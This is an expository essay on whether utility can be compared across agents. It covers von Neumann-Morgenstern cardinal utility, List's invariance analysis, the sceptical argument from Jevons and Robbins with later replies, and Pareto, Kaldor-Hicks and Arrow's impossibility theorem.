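# Comparing Utility Across Agents: Whether It Can Be Done and What a Coherent Measure Requires

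## What a utility function says and what it leaves open

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a claim about how well things go for one person, by that person's own standards, compared with how well they go for someone else. People make such claims all the time. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, imagines a cook who replaces Marmite paté with chocolate crêpes because a guest who finds Marmite revolting gains far more from the switch than a British Marmite connoisseur loses. But the orthodox view in economics, most famously stated by Lionel Robbins in 1932, is that these claims have no empirical meaning.

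In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences among gambles. An agent is anything that chooses consistently enough to have such preferences, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a committee. The function determines how the agent will choose between any two prospects. Even an observer who knew every choice two agents would ever make could not tell from their utility functions how one agent's utility compares with the other's.

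### Building the numbers

Suppose Carla prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a utility function as one that gives the higher number to whichever of two outcomes she prefers, and equal numbers if she is indifferent. Assigning 3, 2 and 1 to tea, coffee and milk meets that condition, and so does assigning 100, 2 and 1. Economists call such a function ordinal because only the order of the numbers means anything, and any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good function. The function therefore doesn't show whether Carla finds coffee nearly as good as tea or barely better than milk.

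An agent's preferences among gambles let us compare the strengths of her preferences among outcomes. A gamble, or lottery, assigns probabilities to outcomes, and an agent who faces uncertainty has preferences among gambles as well as among sure things. The standard construction comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which uses these same three drinks. If Carla chooses a certain cup of coffee over a glass with an equal chance of containing tea or milk, then coffee lies above the midpoint between tea and milk, so her preference for coffee over milk is stronger than her preference for tea over coffee.

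Varying the odds shows exactly where coffee falls between milk and tea. Carla takes the gamble if the chance of tea is high enough and the coffee if it is low enough, and at some chance in between she is indifferent. Suppose that chance is 0.6. Set u(milk) = 0 and u(tea) = 1; then u(coffee) = 0.6. The 0.6 is the difference u(coffee) − u(milk) divided by the difference u(tea) − u(milk). Any other drink ranked between milk and tea gets its number in the same way. A gamble's number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, each weighted by its probability, which economists call the gamble's expected utility. Carla only has to report which of two things she would rather have, and a questioner can repeat the observation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that she never has to estimate how strong a preference is.

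The procedure works only if her preferences satisfy the axioms of the theory. For any two prospects, she must prefer one or be indifferent (completeness). If she prefers x to y and y to z, she must prefer x to z (transitivity). If she prefers y to x, she must also prefer a gamble between the two to x for certain. A small enough chance of a third outcome, however good or bad, must not overturn a preference (continuity). She must care only about the final probabilities, not whether one draw or two successive draws produce them. Modern statements of the theory usually add an explicit independence axiom, which the original left partly implicit. If she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion.

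The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that whenever preferences satisfy these conditions there is a utility function on which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. It also settles how much freedom remains in the numbers. Suppose someone builds a second scale, v, for Carla, with any numbers at all for milk and tea so long as tea has the higher one. If an outcome x is exactly as good, for her, as a gamble with chance p of tea and 1 − p of milk, then

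v(x) = p · v(tea) + (1 − p) · v(milk) = v(milk) + p · [v(tea) − v(milk)].

But p is u(x), the number on the old scale, so v(x) = c + k · u(x), where k is positive. Two scales for the same preferences can therefore differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call such a change a linear transformation, but the usual term now is positive affine transformation. A utility function that is unique up to such a transformation is called cardinal.

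Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged assuming that people can always rank two alternatives. They thought it might be more realistic to allow that people sometimes cannot, in which case utility would be something more like a vector than a single number. They also conceded that their axioms exclude any taste or distaste for gambling itself, apart from its outcomes. They wrote that they had in effect defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

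### What a change of scale leaves alone

Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, uses the example of an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. An even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected utility of 4, a sure vanilla has 5, and a 70 per cent chance of chocolate has 5.6, so the agent likes the 70 per cent chance best and the even chance least. Doubling every number changes the expected utilities to 8, 10 and 11.2, and adding 5 to the original numbers changes them to 9, 10 and 10.6. Neither change affects what the agent chooses. In all three versions, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 per cent as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

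Squaring the numbers gives the outcomes 0, 25 and 64, which are still in the right order. But the even chance of chocolate now has an expected value of 32, more than the 25 for vanilla, so an agent that maximised the expectation of the squared numbers would gamble where the original agent would not. The two sets of numbers are therefore equivalent as ordinal utilities but not as cardinal ones.

As Arbital warns, an agent does not eat ice cream to obtain a further good called utility, because no such good exists. An agent also has no fixed lifetime total of utility, since doubling the scale doubles the total.

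Temperature measurement developed in a similar way, as von Neumann and Morgenstern point out. When people knew only that one body felt warmer than another, any numbers that increased with warmth would do. Gas thermometers left only the zero and the unit to choose, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that utility was in a similar position, and they cautioned against declaring any quantity permanently unmeasurable. But the analogy doesn't extend to comparisons between agents. Anyone can reconcile two thermometers with different markings by dipping both in melting ice and then in boiling water, because each time both are at the same temperature. Giving two people the same outcome doesn't align their utility scales in this way, since one may love it and the other hate it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said themselves that they were considering only one person's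 utilities, and they claimed nothing about comparisons between people.

### Two people, two outcomes

The problem arises when someone has to choose for more than one agent. Ann assigns 1 to outcome a and 0 to outcome b. Ben assigns 0 to a and 0.6 to b. A chooser who adds up their utilities gets 1 for a and 0.6 for b, and picks a. If Ben's numbers are doubled, he still prefers b and would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles, so nobody could tell the old numbers from the new by observing his behaviour. But the totals are now 1 for a and 1.2 for b, and the chooser picks b. Any multiplier above 5/3 has this effect, and nothing in Ben's preferences favours a multiplier on one side of 5/3 over one on the other.

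Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change which outcome has the larger sum, but it can change which outcome is better for the person who seems worse off. If Ben's original numbers are raised by 10 in both outcomes, the totals become 11 and 10.6, and a still wins by 0.4 because the extra 10 cancels out of the difference. But Ben now looks far better off than Ann in either outcome, so a chooser who cared only about the worse-off of the two would consider only Ann and pick a. If Ann's numbers are raised by 10 instead, the same chooser picks b. The sum therefore depends on the size of Ann's unit relative to Ben's, and the concern for the worse-off depends on where their scales sit relative to each other, but preferences determine neither.

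### Levels, units and the zero line

List gives exact definitions of the comparisons at stake. Write uᵢ(x) for person i's utility in outcome x. A level comparison is a claim that one person's utility in some outcome is at least as high as another person's in some outcome, the same or a different one:

uᵢ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y).

A unit comparison is a claim about the size of one person's gain or loss relative to another's, when the first moves from y₁ to x₁ and the second from y₂ to x₂:

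[uᵢ(x₁) − uᵢ(y₁)] / [uⱼ(x₂) − uⱼ(y₂)] = λ.

In the example, when a replaces b, Ann gains about 1.67 times as much utility as Ben loses on the original numbers. Doubling Ben's numbers reduces that ratio to about 0.83.

List adds a less familiar kind, the zero-line comparison, which is a claim that a person's utility in some outcome is above, at or below zero. Although each claim is about only one person, he counts it as interpersonal because it sorts people into those above, on and below the line. The comparison makes sense only if zero marks something, such as the boundary between pleasure and pain.

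List uses invariance to test whether claims of these kinds are meaningful. He starts with an assumption about which rescalings leave the information in the numbers unchanged. A type of comparison is then meaningful only if every permitted rescaling preserves it. If the numbers represent only each person's preferences among gambles, the permitted rescalings are the positive affine transformations, chosen separately for each person. Doubling Ben's numbers and leaving Ann's alone is one of these, so the claim that Ann gains more than Ben loses fails the test. Other assumptions about the numbers permit other comparisons, and List sets them out in a table, slightly shortened here.

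| What the numbers are assumed to measure | Permitted rescaling | Levels | Units | Zero line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, nothing comparable | A separate increasing function for each person | No | No | No |
| Cardinal, nothing comparable | A separate positive affine transformation for each person | No | No | No |
| Ratio scale, levels and units not comparable | A separate positive multiplier for each person, no added constants | No | No | Yes |
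| Ordinal, comparable levels | One increasing function for everybody | Yes | No | No |
| Cardinal, comparable units | One positive multiplier for everybody, a separate constant for each person | No | Yes | No |
| Cardinal, comparable levels and units | One positive affine transformation for everybody | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratio scale, comparable levels and units | One positive multiplier for everybody, no added constants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

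The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives each agent a cardinal utility function, which makes it possible to compare the sizes of utility differences on that agent's own scale. It doesn't relate one agent's scale to another's, so it permits no more comparisons between people than purely ordinal utility does.

The table allows comparisons of levels or units only where it ties the rescaling of one person's numbers to the rescaling of another's. A shared multiplier cancels out of a ratio of gains, and applying the same increasing function to both sides of an inequality preserves it. Comparing Ann with Ben therefore requires finding or stipulating such a tie. A rule that fixes the scale, for instance by assigning 0 to every agent's worst outcome and 1 to the best, stipulates the tie and needs a justification. The test shows only that preferences alone are not enough to make the comparison. A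 justification may still exist, and List himself holds that comparisons are possible on other grounds.

### Three things called utility

Some of the disagreement about comparing utility comes from the word itself. In plain English "utility" means usefulness, and Broome (1991), in *Utility*, traces how Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, which Bentham treated as equivalent. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) return to that tradition in *Back to Bentham?* and separate experienced utility, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, from decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision. The two can differ. People make systematic errors when they judge past episodes as good or bad, and Kahneman and colleagues note that these errors can lead them to prefer a dominated option, one that is worse than an available alternative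 in some respect and better in none. A utility function built from such a person's choices would record a preference for the worse experience.

Economists also use "utility" to mean welfare, or how good a person's situation is for that person. A social welfare function, a rule that turns the utilities of all members of a group into one ranking of outcomes, usually has the form W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where the u's stand for how well off people are. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that elsewhere in economics the same letter only represents preferences, and that the shared word has encouraged economists to treat this representation as a measure of welfare. He gives the name Bernoulli's Hypothesis to the assumption that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a positive affine function of a person's good. The hypothesis implies that one unit of benefit for certain is exactly as good for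 someone as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds this implausible because the risk itself may be bad for her.

A person's utility could instead be the square root of her welfare. If her welfare from none, one and two units is 0, 1 and 2, her utilities are 0, 1 and about 1.41. An even chance of two units or none then has an expected utility of about 0.71, so she prefers one unit for certain, which has a utility of 1. These utilities predict her choices perfectly, but anyone who read them as amounts of welfare would get the proportions wrong.

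Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951, in a passage Broome quotes, that one could replace the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root. He granted that the original scale makes the laws of choice easier to state, but objected that giving it ethical weight would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income. John Harsanyi, another economist, held that these utilities do express the subjective importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome thinks Harsanyi was arguing here only from the meaning of a word, though he allows that Harsanyi's work contains a much better defence.

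Whether one agent's preferences are better fulfilled than another's is a question about utility as a representation of preference. It can arise even for agents that feel nothing, such as a committee that has consistent preferences and therefore a utility function. Comparing two people's happiness is a different problem. Happiness is a state of mind that presumably has some intensity whether or not an outsider can measure it, so the obstacle is access. List, whose argument concerns utility as a mental state, assumes that only the person concerned can experience it. With preferences, complete access would not help, because an observer with a full record of how Ann and Ben rank every gamble still could not determine Ben's multiplier from it. Finding that Ann's preferences are better fulfilled would also show that she has the better life only if a person's good consists in getting what she prefers.

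Measuring fulfilment also requires more than a bare utility. On the ice-cream scale of 0, 5 and 8, vanilla has five eighths of the top score, but adding 5 to every number changes that to ten thirteenths. Vanilla's position between the worst outcome and the best stays the same, since (5 − 0)/(8 − 0) and (10 − 5)/(13 − 5) are both 0.625. That position is the outcome's degree of fulfilment, which is 0 at the agent's worst possible outcome and 1 at its best. Because it is the same on every scale that represents the agent's preferences, the claim that Ann's degree of fulfilment is higher than Ben's passes List's test even when each person's scale can vary independently. It does not follow that equal degrees of fulfilment are equal utilities, and one would naturally doubt that they are if the worst that can happen to Ben is the wrong flavour of ice cream and the worst that can happen to Ann is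 starvation.

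## The argument that utilities cannot be compared, and the replies

The case against comparing utilities is older than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, one of the books that introduced marginal utility into economics, Jevons (1871) observed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If the difference held "in a like ratio in all directions", nobody could ever discover it, because each person weighs her motives only against her own other motives. Jevons added that economists would not need to compare the feelings of different minds even if they could (quoted in Levy and Peart 2016).

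Jevons's thousandfold difference is a multiplier like the one that doubled Ben's numbers, and no choice among gambles would reveal it. The philosopher Robert Nozick later used the name "utility monster" for someone who gets enormously more utility out of things than other people do. Robbins added a point about introspection: A cannot use it to measure what is going on in B's mind, and B cannot use it to measure what is going on in A's. Together the two points make an argument:

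1. A claim that compares two people's utilities has empirical meaning only if some possible evidence would settle it.
2. The only evidence about a person's utility is what she chooses and what she finds by introspection.
3. Her choices fix her utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, and her introspection reaches only her own mind.
4. So no evidence settles the comparison. It has no empirical meaning, and anyone who makes it is expressing a value judgement.

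The claim that utility comparisons are value judgements is the easiest to fault. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Ng attributes it to Robbins and points out that even if one person gains more from a policy than another loses, it doesn't follow that anyone should adopt the policy. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that society ought to maximise total welfare. Someone who thought society ought to minimise total welfare could accept the same comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Ng therefore classes comparisons as subjective judgements of fact. He seems right, but a sceptic can agree and still ask what evidence could support a comparison.

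### Evidence beyond choice

People use evidence besides choice and introspection, such as faces and voices. List asks how much such evidence could establish if there were far more of it than anyone will ever have. He imagines an observer who has a complete record of everyone's preferences and a further measurement that rises with utility and uses one scale for everybody. The measurement might be heartbeat, neural activity, or how spontaneously someone picks one option over another when she has to choose.

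Suppose a brain scanner reads 50 when Ann eats a crêpe and 50 when Ben does, and that the reading is ten times the utility. Both then have a utility of 5. But a sceptic can reply that Ben's utility is 50, and that his brain produces one point on the scanner for each unit of utility where Ann's produces ten. All the readings and choices would be the same. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that utility turns into readings in the same way in everybody. With that assumption, readings for single outcomes settle level comparisons, and readings for switches between outcomes settle unit comparisons. List finds that without it, the observer knows no more about how Ann compares with Ben than he could learn from their preferences alone. The second premise is therefore false, but correcting it doesn't by itself defeat the argument.

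Ng thinks the assumption has good support. He argues that the belief that minds cannot be compared depends on a belief in souls, whereas evolution, split-brain experiments and neurology all suggest that the mind has a material basis. Comparison should then be possible in principle, even if it is not yet accurate in practice. He also proposes measuring utility in units of the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. Everyone has such a unit because nobody is infinitely sensitive. The economist Francis Edgeworth had already taken it as an axiom that these increments are equal for all people, and Ng derives their equality from other axioms.

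If the mind is material, two people whose brains are in exactly the same state presumably feel the same, but no two brains ever are. Ann and Ben may each have a smallest perceptible increment of pleasure, but we need a further principle, which brain scans cannot provide, to conclude that his increment is as pleasant as hers.

### The parallel with translation

In his own answer, List concedes most of this but rejects the inference from "no evidence settles how utilities compare" to "utilities cannot be compared". He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. A linguist notices that speakers of an unknown language assent to "Gavagai!" exactly when she would assent to "Rabbit!", so she translates "Gavagai!" as "Rabbit!". But "Undetached rabbit part!" would fit their behaviour equally well if she adjusted her translations of other sentences to match. Quine held that even a complete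 record of the speakers' behaviour would not single out one translation.

In List's terms, observations underdetermine a claim if they are consistent with both the claim and some incompatible rival. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact about which of the two is true. Quine thought that all possible observations underdetermine physics, but that there is still a truth about the physical world. He thought there was no such truth about translation. Jevons's argument, if it works, shows that the evidence underdetermines comparisons of utility. A sceptic who claims that these comparisons are also indeterminate has to add that there is no fact about whether Ben is a thousand times more susceptible than Ann. Jevons himself wrote of a difference that we could never discover, which suggests that he thought there might be one.

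Translation is still possible even if it is indeterminate. Once the linguist has adopted a scheme, whether two sentences mean the same has a definite answer within it. English speakers take each other's "Rabbit!" to mean rabbit because that is the simplest reading that fits the evidence, and long-standing convention supports it. List proposes two similar ways of choosing among rival assignments of utility.

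One way to make utilities comparable is to give certain states normative significance and stipulate that they are worth the same to everyone. Take a state of deprivation and a state of saturation, in which a person has all the goods she could use, and assign everybody 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Each person's preferences over gambles between these states then determine the utility of her other states. Suppose Ann is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of saturation and a 0.6 chance of deprivation, while for Ben the chance of saturation has to be 0.7. Ann's utility is then 0.4 and Ben's is 0.7, so Ben is better off, and the sizes of their gains and losses can be compared too. A weaker stipulation, that the move from deprivation to saturation is worth the same to everyone, gives unit comparisons without level comparisons. List allows the states to differ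 from person to person, since what deprives one may not deprive another. He thinks we often make everyday comparisons in this way. For example, if two similar people have similar jobs, happy families and many friends, we assume that they are about equally well off.

This method excludes utility monsters by stipulation. Someone who suspected that deprivation is a thousand times worse for Ben than for Ann could not use it to check, and List says that it is not empirical. It has to be justified on ethical grounds, for instance by the idea that everybody's deprivation should matter equally.

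List's other way is to accept that utility has the same outward signs in everybody. Realists such as Ng accept this as a truth about minds, but one can also accept it as a rule of method. Harsanyi argued in 1955 that when two people behave alike in every relevant observable respect, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis", so we may assume that people with similar preferences and reactions get the same utility from similar situations. Donald Davidson, who had hinted at the parallel with translation before List, gave the sceptic's answer that there is no scientific reason "to postulate anything at all". A scientist with no grounds for positing a difference may also have none for positing equality, and can decline to compare.

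That answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict what people will choose, but it is less useful to a doctor who has one dose of painkiller and two patients showing the same signs of pain. She has to act, and she has no reason to assume that either patient is suffering more.

### Justified belief without proof

Coakley (2015) builds a method on this kind of reasoning in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*. He argues that sceptics demand evidence that entails a unique answer, which evidence for a general theory rarely does. On his view, we need justified beliefs, even though these may turn out to be false.

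Coakley imagines ten students who each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string in private. Seven report that their red piece is longer, and three that their blue piece is. Someone who knows nothing else is justified in believing that the red pieces are longer in total. One student, Robert, may have cut more string than all the others combined, but he may equally have cut much less, so it would be biased to give his report extra weight without evidence. Coakley calls this principle Unbiasedness, that everyone's information should be treated alike unless there is a reason not to. He adds a principle of Coherence, that beliefs about a total should follow from beliefs about its parts.

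For welfare the method goes like this. Begin with no opinion about which arrangement contains more welfare overall. Each time a person ranks arrangement R above some alternative, raise R's expected value by a fixed amount, and each time a person ranks R below some alternative, lower it by the same amount. R then has a higher expected total than B exactly when

(times people rank R higher − times people rank R lower) > (times people rank B higher − times people rank B lower).

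The count uses only rankings, so it needs less evidence than a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function would provide. It also violates a condition of Arrow's impossibility theorem, one that Coakley rejects as a constraint on belief.

One of Coakley's own cases shows how much depends on the list of options. A king can take all of a peasant's property, take half, or take three quarters and spend a week digging turnips, and he prefers them in that order. The peasant would rather lose half than three quarters, and three quarters than everything. Taking everything scores +2 from the king and −2 from the peasant, for a total of 0. Taking three quarters and digging turnips scores −2 from the king and 0 from the peasant, for a total of −2. The count ranks taking everything above digging turnips, which Coakley agrees is absurd. He replies that these three options are a biased selection, and that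 a justified belief has to draw on a fairer one.

But rankings do not show which selection of options is fair. Suppose the king prefers A to B and the peasant prefers B to A. Add a hundred more options that the king ranks between A and B and the peasant ranks below both. The king's preference for A over B now counts about a hundred times as much as the peasant's preference for B over A. We would need independent grounds for saying that the extra options distort the result, and it is hard to see what those grounds could be except a prior view about how much is at stake for each man.

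Pieces of string have lengths on a common scale before anyone measures them, but a believer in indeterminacy denies that utilities do. Coakley suggests that the overall good may instead be a construct, namely whatever we would be justified in believing it to be if we had all the information about how arrangements compare for each individual. There could then be no undetected utility monster. But equal weighting then becomes part of what the total means, and its main support is the moral principle that all human beings deserve equal concern, which Coakley endorses.

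### Desire, interpretation and feeling

Davidson himself held that attributing desires to someone already involves comparing her with oneself. To work out what another person believes and wants, an interpreter has to assume that she mostly makes sense by the interpreter's own standards of what is true and worth wanting. If he is right, the sceptic cannot first grant that Ann and Ben have desires of various strengths and only then ask whether those strengths can be compared.

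Whether it is right depends on what an interpretation must do to be correct. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams starts with a simple theory on which an interpretation assigns a person beliefs and strengths of desire, and is correct if it makes sense of her choices. This theory leaves each person's scale as arbitrary as before, so an interpreter can attribute desires to both Ann and Ben without comparing the strengths of those desires.

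Williams describes a man, Bob, who hates running, walking and almost everything else, though he hates some things less than others. A second man has the same preferences with the same relative gaps, but he loves almost everything. The two have had the same sensory experiences and would make the same choices, though Bob would be choosing the least bad option and the other man the most delightful. Williams holds that the second man desires running more than Bob does, and wants a theory that gives this answer. Requiring an interpretation to make people's desires reasonable doesn't help, because the same desires would be reasonable for both men, and the interpreter would wrongly conclude that they want running equally.

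The two men differ in how things feel to them, so Williams adds feelings to the evidence and proposes a norm that links feeling to desire. Any pleasure a person takes in believing that something is so should be matched by an equally strong desire for it for its own sake, and any displeasure by an equally strong aversion. The feeling need not be a reason to have the matching desire, since someone who enjoys other people's suffering ought to change the feeling instead. With this norm in place, an interpreter looking for the assignment that makes each man most rational will give Bob low desires and the other man high ones.

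The strength of people's feelings often doesn't match the strength of their desires. Williams discusses a woman who devotes much of her life to campaigning against climate change but feels little worse about it than about someone cutting in front of her in a queue. He says that she is to that extent irrational, and he acknowledges that his theory has not yet been shown to work for ordinary cases. A follower of Jevons will have a more basic objection, to Williams's assumption that everyone's feelings lie in one common space with dimensions for pleasantness and arousal, as colour experiences might lie in a common space of colours. If they do, comparisons of feeling can support comparisons of desire. But Jevons denied that feelings themselves can be compared between people, and Williams gives no argument against this.

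### Shared ancestry

The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 1995 that natural selection has made people so alike that one person can reliably simulate another's mind. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, reconstructs the reasoning by analogy with the liver. Livers matter for survival, and if there is one best way for a liver to work, selection will push every human liver towards it. Utility functions also matter for survival, because they guide choices. Humans are also closely related, with a genetic diversity of about 0.1 per cent. One might therefore expect people to evaluate things on much the same scale, even though they want different things.

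Schulz finds the argument unconvincing as it stands. Things that are broadly similar can still differ greatly. Most sugar maple leaves may be about 4.5 inches across, for example, but some are 3 inches and some are 6. Selection can also favour more than one design, as it may have done with haemoglobin production in Tibetan highlanders, and culture shapes much of what people value. Jevons's point adds a further difficulty, because selection acts on what organisms do. A thousandfold difference in scale does not change what anyone does, so selection could not have removed it.

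Schulz offers a cultural argument instead. People may learn from stories and rituals how intensely to want things. Stoic lectures recommend restraint, for example, while Jacob in the Bible tears his clothes in grief and refuses comfort. A utility scale that makes no difference to survival could then spread because the story that teaches it also teaches something useful. In Schulz's computer model, ten founding families each start with one of a hundred farming practices and one of a hundred utility scales, chosen at random. The family with the best farming practice determines the society's founding myth, which passes on both that practice and the family's scale. Better farmers have more children. Children copy their parents with small errors, then move towards the practice and scale in the myth. Within each society the scales converge, to between 70 and 80 in one run and between 25 and 35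 in another. Schulz concludes that comparisons may sometimes be possible within a culture and will be harder between cultures.

The scales converge in the model because it is built so that children can copy them. Schulz argues that real children can do this too, since stories reveal differences of scale that behaviour hides, but he grants that people may learn only how to express their evaluations. If a society taught everyone to grieve loudly, for example, an observer could not tell whether it had also taught them to feel equal grief.

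### Agreeing on a rate of exchange

Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, explain everyday comparisons without supposing that there is a common scale to find. Adam and Eve have to decide who washes the dishes, and each is willing to do them if the other minds more. Each has an opinion about how large Eve's range of utility is, from her worst outcome to her best, relative to Adam's. Adam's opinion is the ratio

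a₀ = [u(Eve's best) − u(Eve's worst)] / [u(Adam's best) − u(Adam's worst)],

where u is a utility function that covers Adam's outcomes and, as he imagines them, Eve's. The ratio stays the same however Adam rescales u. Eve's function gives her own opinion, e₀. When the two ratios differ, Adam and Eve may disagree about who minds the dishes more, and after talking it over each may move towards the other's view.

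Narens and Skyrms assume that the gap between the ratios after each round is a continuous function f of the gap before it, with f(0) = 0 and f(d) < d whenever d is positive. They prove that the gap then shrinks to zero. It keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it must approach some limit r. Because f is continuous, f(r) = r, which is possible only if r = 0. The proof requires some good will from the parties, who may never agree if one of them moves away for strategic reasons.

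The value Adam and Eve settle on depends on how far each moves toward the other in each round. Suppose Adam starts at 1 and Eve at 4. If Adam moves by one eighth of the gap in each round and Eve by two eighths, they will settle on 2. If Adam moves by two eighths and Eve by one eighth, they will settle on 3. Eve's preferences over her own outcomes are the same in both cases, but her gains and losses count for 50% more in the second, where she moves less than Adam.

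That makes the agreement look less like a discovery, since the answer to a factual question should not depend on who gives way. In 2008, Narens and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had suggested that people mistake such conventions for objective facts, and had proposed a test. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them to Adam's, and Adam and a third person, Susanne, agree to multiply Adam's by 2 to convert them to hers. Eve's utilities should then convert to Susanne's at a rate of 4. But if Eve and Susanne made their own agreement separately, they may have settled on 3.

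Narens and Skyrms say the difficulty is finding such data. An inconsistent trio would not prove that there is no fact about how their utilities compare, since two of the three might have misjudged a real quantity. If all three had talked together, consistency would prove little, because talking can remove inconsistencies whether or not there is such a fact. Consistent rates among people who had only dealt in pairs would be better evidence of a real common scale, though those people might also have picked up a shared convention from their culture.

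Narens and Skyrms think it is more productive to treat comparisons as social contracts than as attempts to find an optimum or obey a moral rule. A sceptic can accept this, because Adam and Eve can use the contract to decide who should wash the dishes without either having to claim that Eve really minds more.

### Agents unlike ourselves

Most of these replies rely on some likeness between the agents, and they weaken or fail without it. Under Harsanyi's rule, we may not posit hidden differences behind similar behaviour, but a human and an octopus have few reactions in common, and the rule doesn't cover reactions that differ. A committee can have consistent preferences, but it has no heartbeat or facial expression to measure. The evolutionary argument applies only within a species, and Schulz's version perhaps only within a culture. Williams's reply applies only to agents whose feelings lie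 in the same space as ours, which excludes agents that feel nothing and may exclude animals whose feelings have a different structure. Ng's smallest perceptible increments might exist in any creature that feels pleasure, but the claim that an octopus's increment equals a person's would be an unsupported assumption.

Davidson's interpreter also has less basis for interpreting an agent that shares fewer of her beliefs and values. An agent could satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so have a utility function, while wanting things that no human interpreter could see any point in. Davidson's argument gives no reason to think that such an agent's desires are comparable with ours.

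List's stipulation about deprivation and saturation doesn't require agents to have similar minds or, because he lets the states differ from one agent to another, similar needs. But someone has to say what deprivation would be for a committee, and why it should matter as much as a person's hunger. Coakley's count needs only a ranking, so it would give a committee's preferences the same weight as a person's, although a principle of equal concern for human beings offers no reason to do so. Narens and Skyrms need agents that can understand each other's proposed exchange rates and are willing to adjust their own. Two very strange agents might manage that, but an animal that cannot negotiate would have no say in the rate at which others trade its losses against their gains.

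## What a group can decide without comparing utilities

Ann and Ben can make some decisions together even if nobody can compare their utilities. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers it and it makes nobody worse off by their own preferences. An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. Finding the Pareto improvements requires only each person's own ranking of the options. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2009) describes how some economists responded to Robbins by recommending a policy only if it is a Pareto improvement on the status quo, and leaving every other choice to politics.

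The Pareto criterion leaves nearly every decision to politics. If two selfish people divide a cake and each always wants more, every division that wastes nothing is Pareto optimal, even if one person gets the whole cake. Larger groups usually have fewer possible Pareto improvements, because a single objector can rule one out. If two members of a group have exactly opposite preferences and are never indifferent between two options, every option is Pareto optimal, whatever the other members want.

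In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If the winners do pay, the change and the payment together are a Pareto improvement. If they don't, the losers are worse off, and the test has in effect used money to compare their loss with the winners' gain. Pivato objects that using money this way favours the rich, because an extra pound usually matters less to them and they can outbid everyone else.

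### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can fail to turn the rankings of a group's members into one ranking of all the options, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one person ranks three options in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no option can be ranked first.

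Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every other rule has some comparable defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in what is now their standard form:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a circle (social ordering).
- If everybody prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y (weak Pareto).
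- There is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows (non-dictatorship).
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two options (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

If there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Arrow allowed the rule to use only rankings, because he thought that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". Amartya Sen later extended the framework so that a rule could use utility functions, and found that cardinal utilities alone do not avoid the impossibility. Under the independence condition, a rule that ranks x against y can use only each person's utilities for x and y. If Ann's utilities are 7 and 2, a positive affine transformation can turn them into 1 and 0, or any other pair with the larger number first. Her utilities for a single pair of options therefore contain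 no more information than her ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

Comparisons between people do avoid it. Suppose the three people in Condorcet's example have these utilities, all on one common scale:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Second person | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Third person | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ranking the options by the sum of their utilities needs only unit comparisons and puts B first. Ranking them by the utility of whoever is worst off, in the spirit of John Rawls's difference principle, needs only level comparisons and puts C first. Both rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions once independence allows a rule to use comparable utilities for the two options being ranked. Neither can produce a circular ranking, because each assigns every option a single number. But they put different options first,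 so being able to compare utilities doesn't by itself tell a group which rule to use.

A group can also avoid the theorem by giving up one of the other conditions. Suppose the options lie along a line, for example from low taxes to high, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Majority voting among an odd number of people then produces a ranking, but this helps only groups whose preferences have this shape. The Borda count works for all preferences but violates independence. With four candidates, it gives each voter's first choice four points, the second three, and so on. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B falls to 9 and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before. The Borda count also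 assumes that a step in one person's ranking is worth as much as a step in anyone else's, as Coakley's count did.

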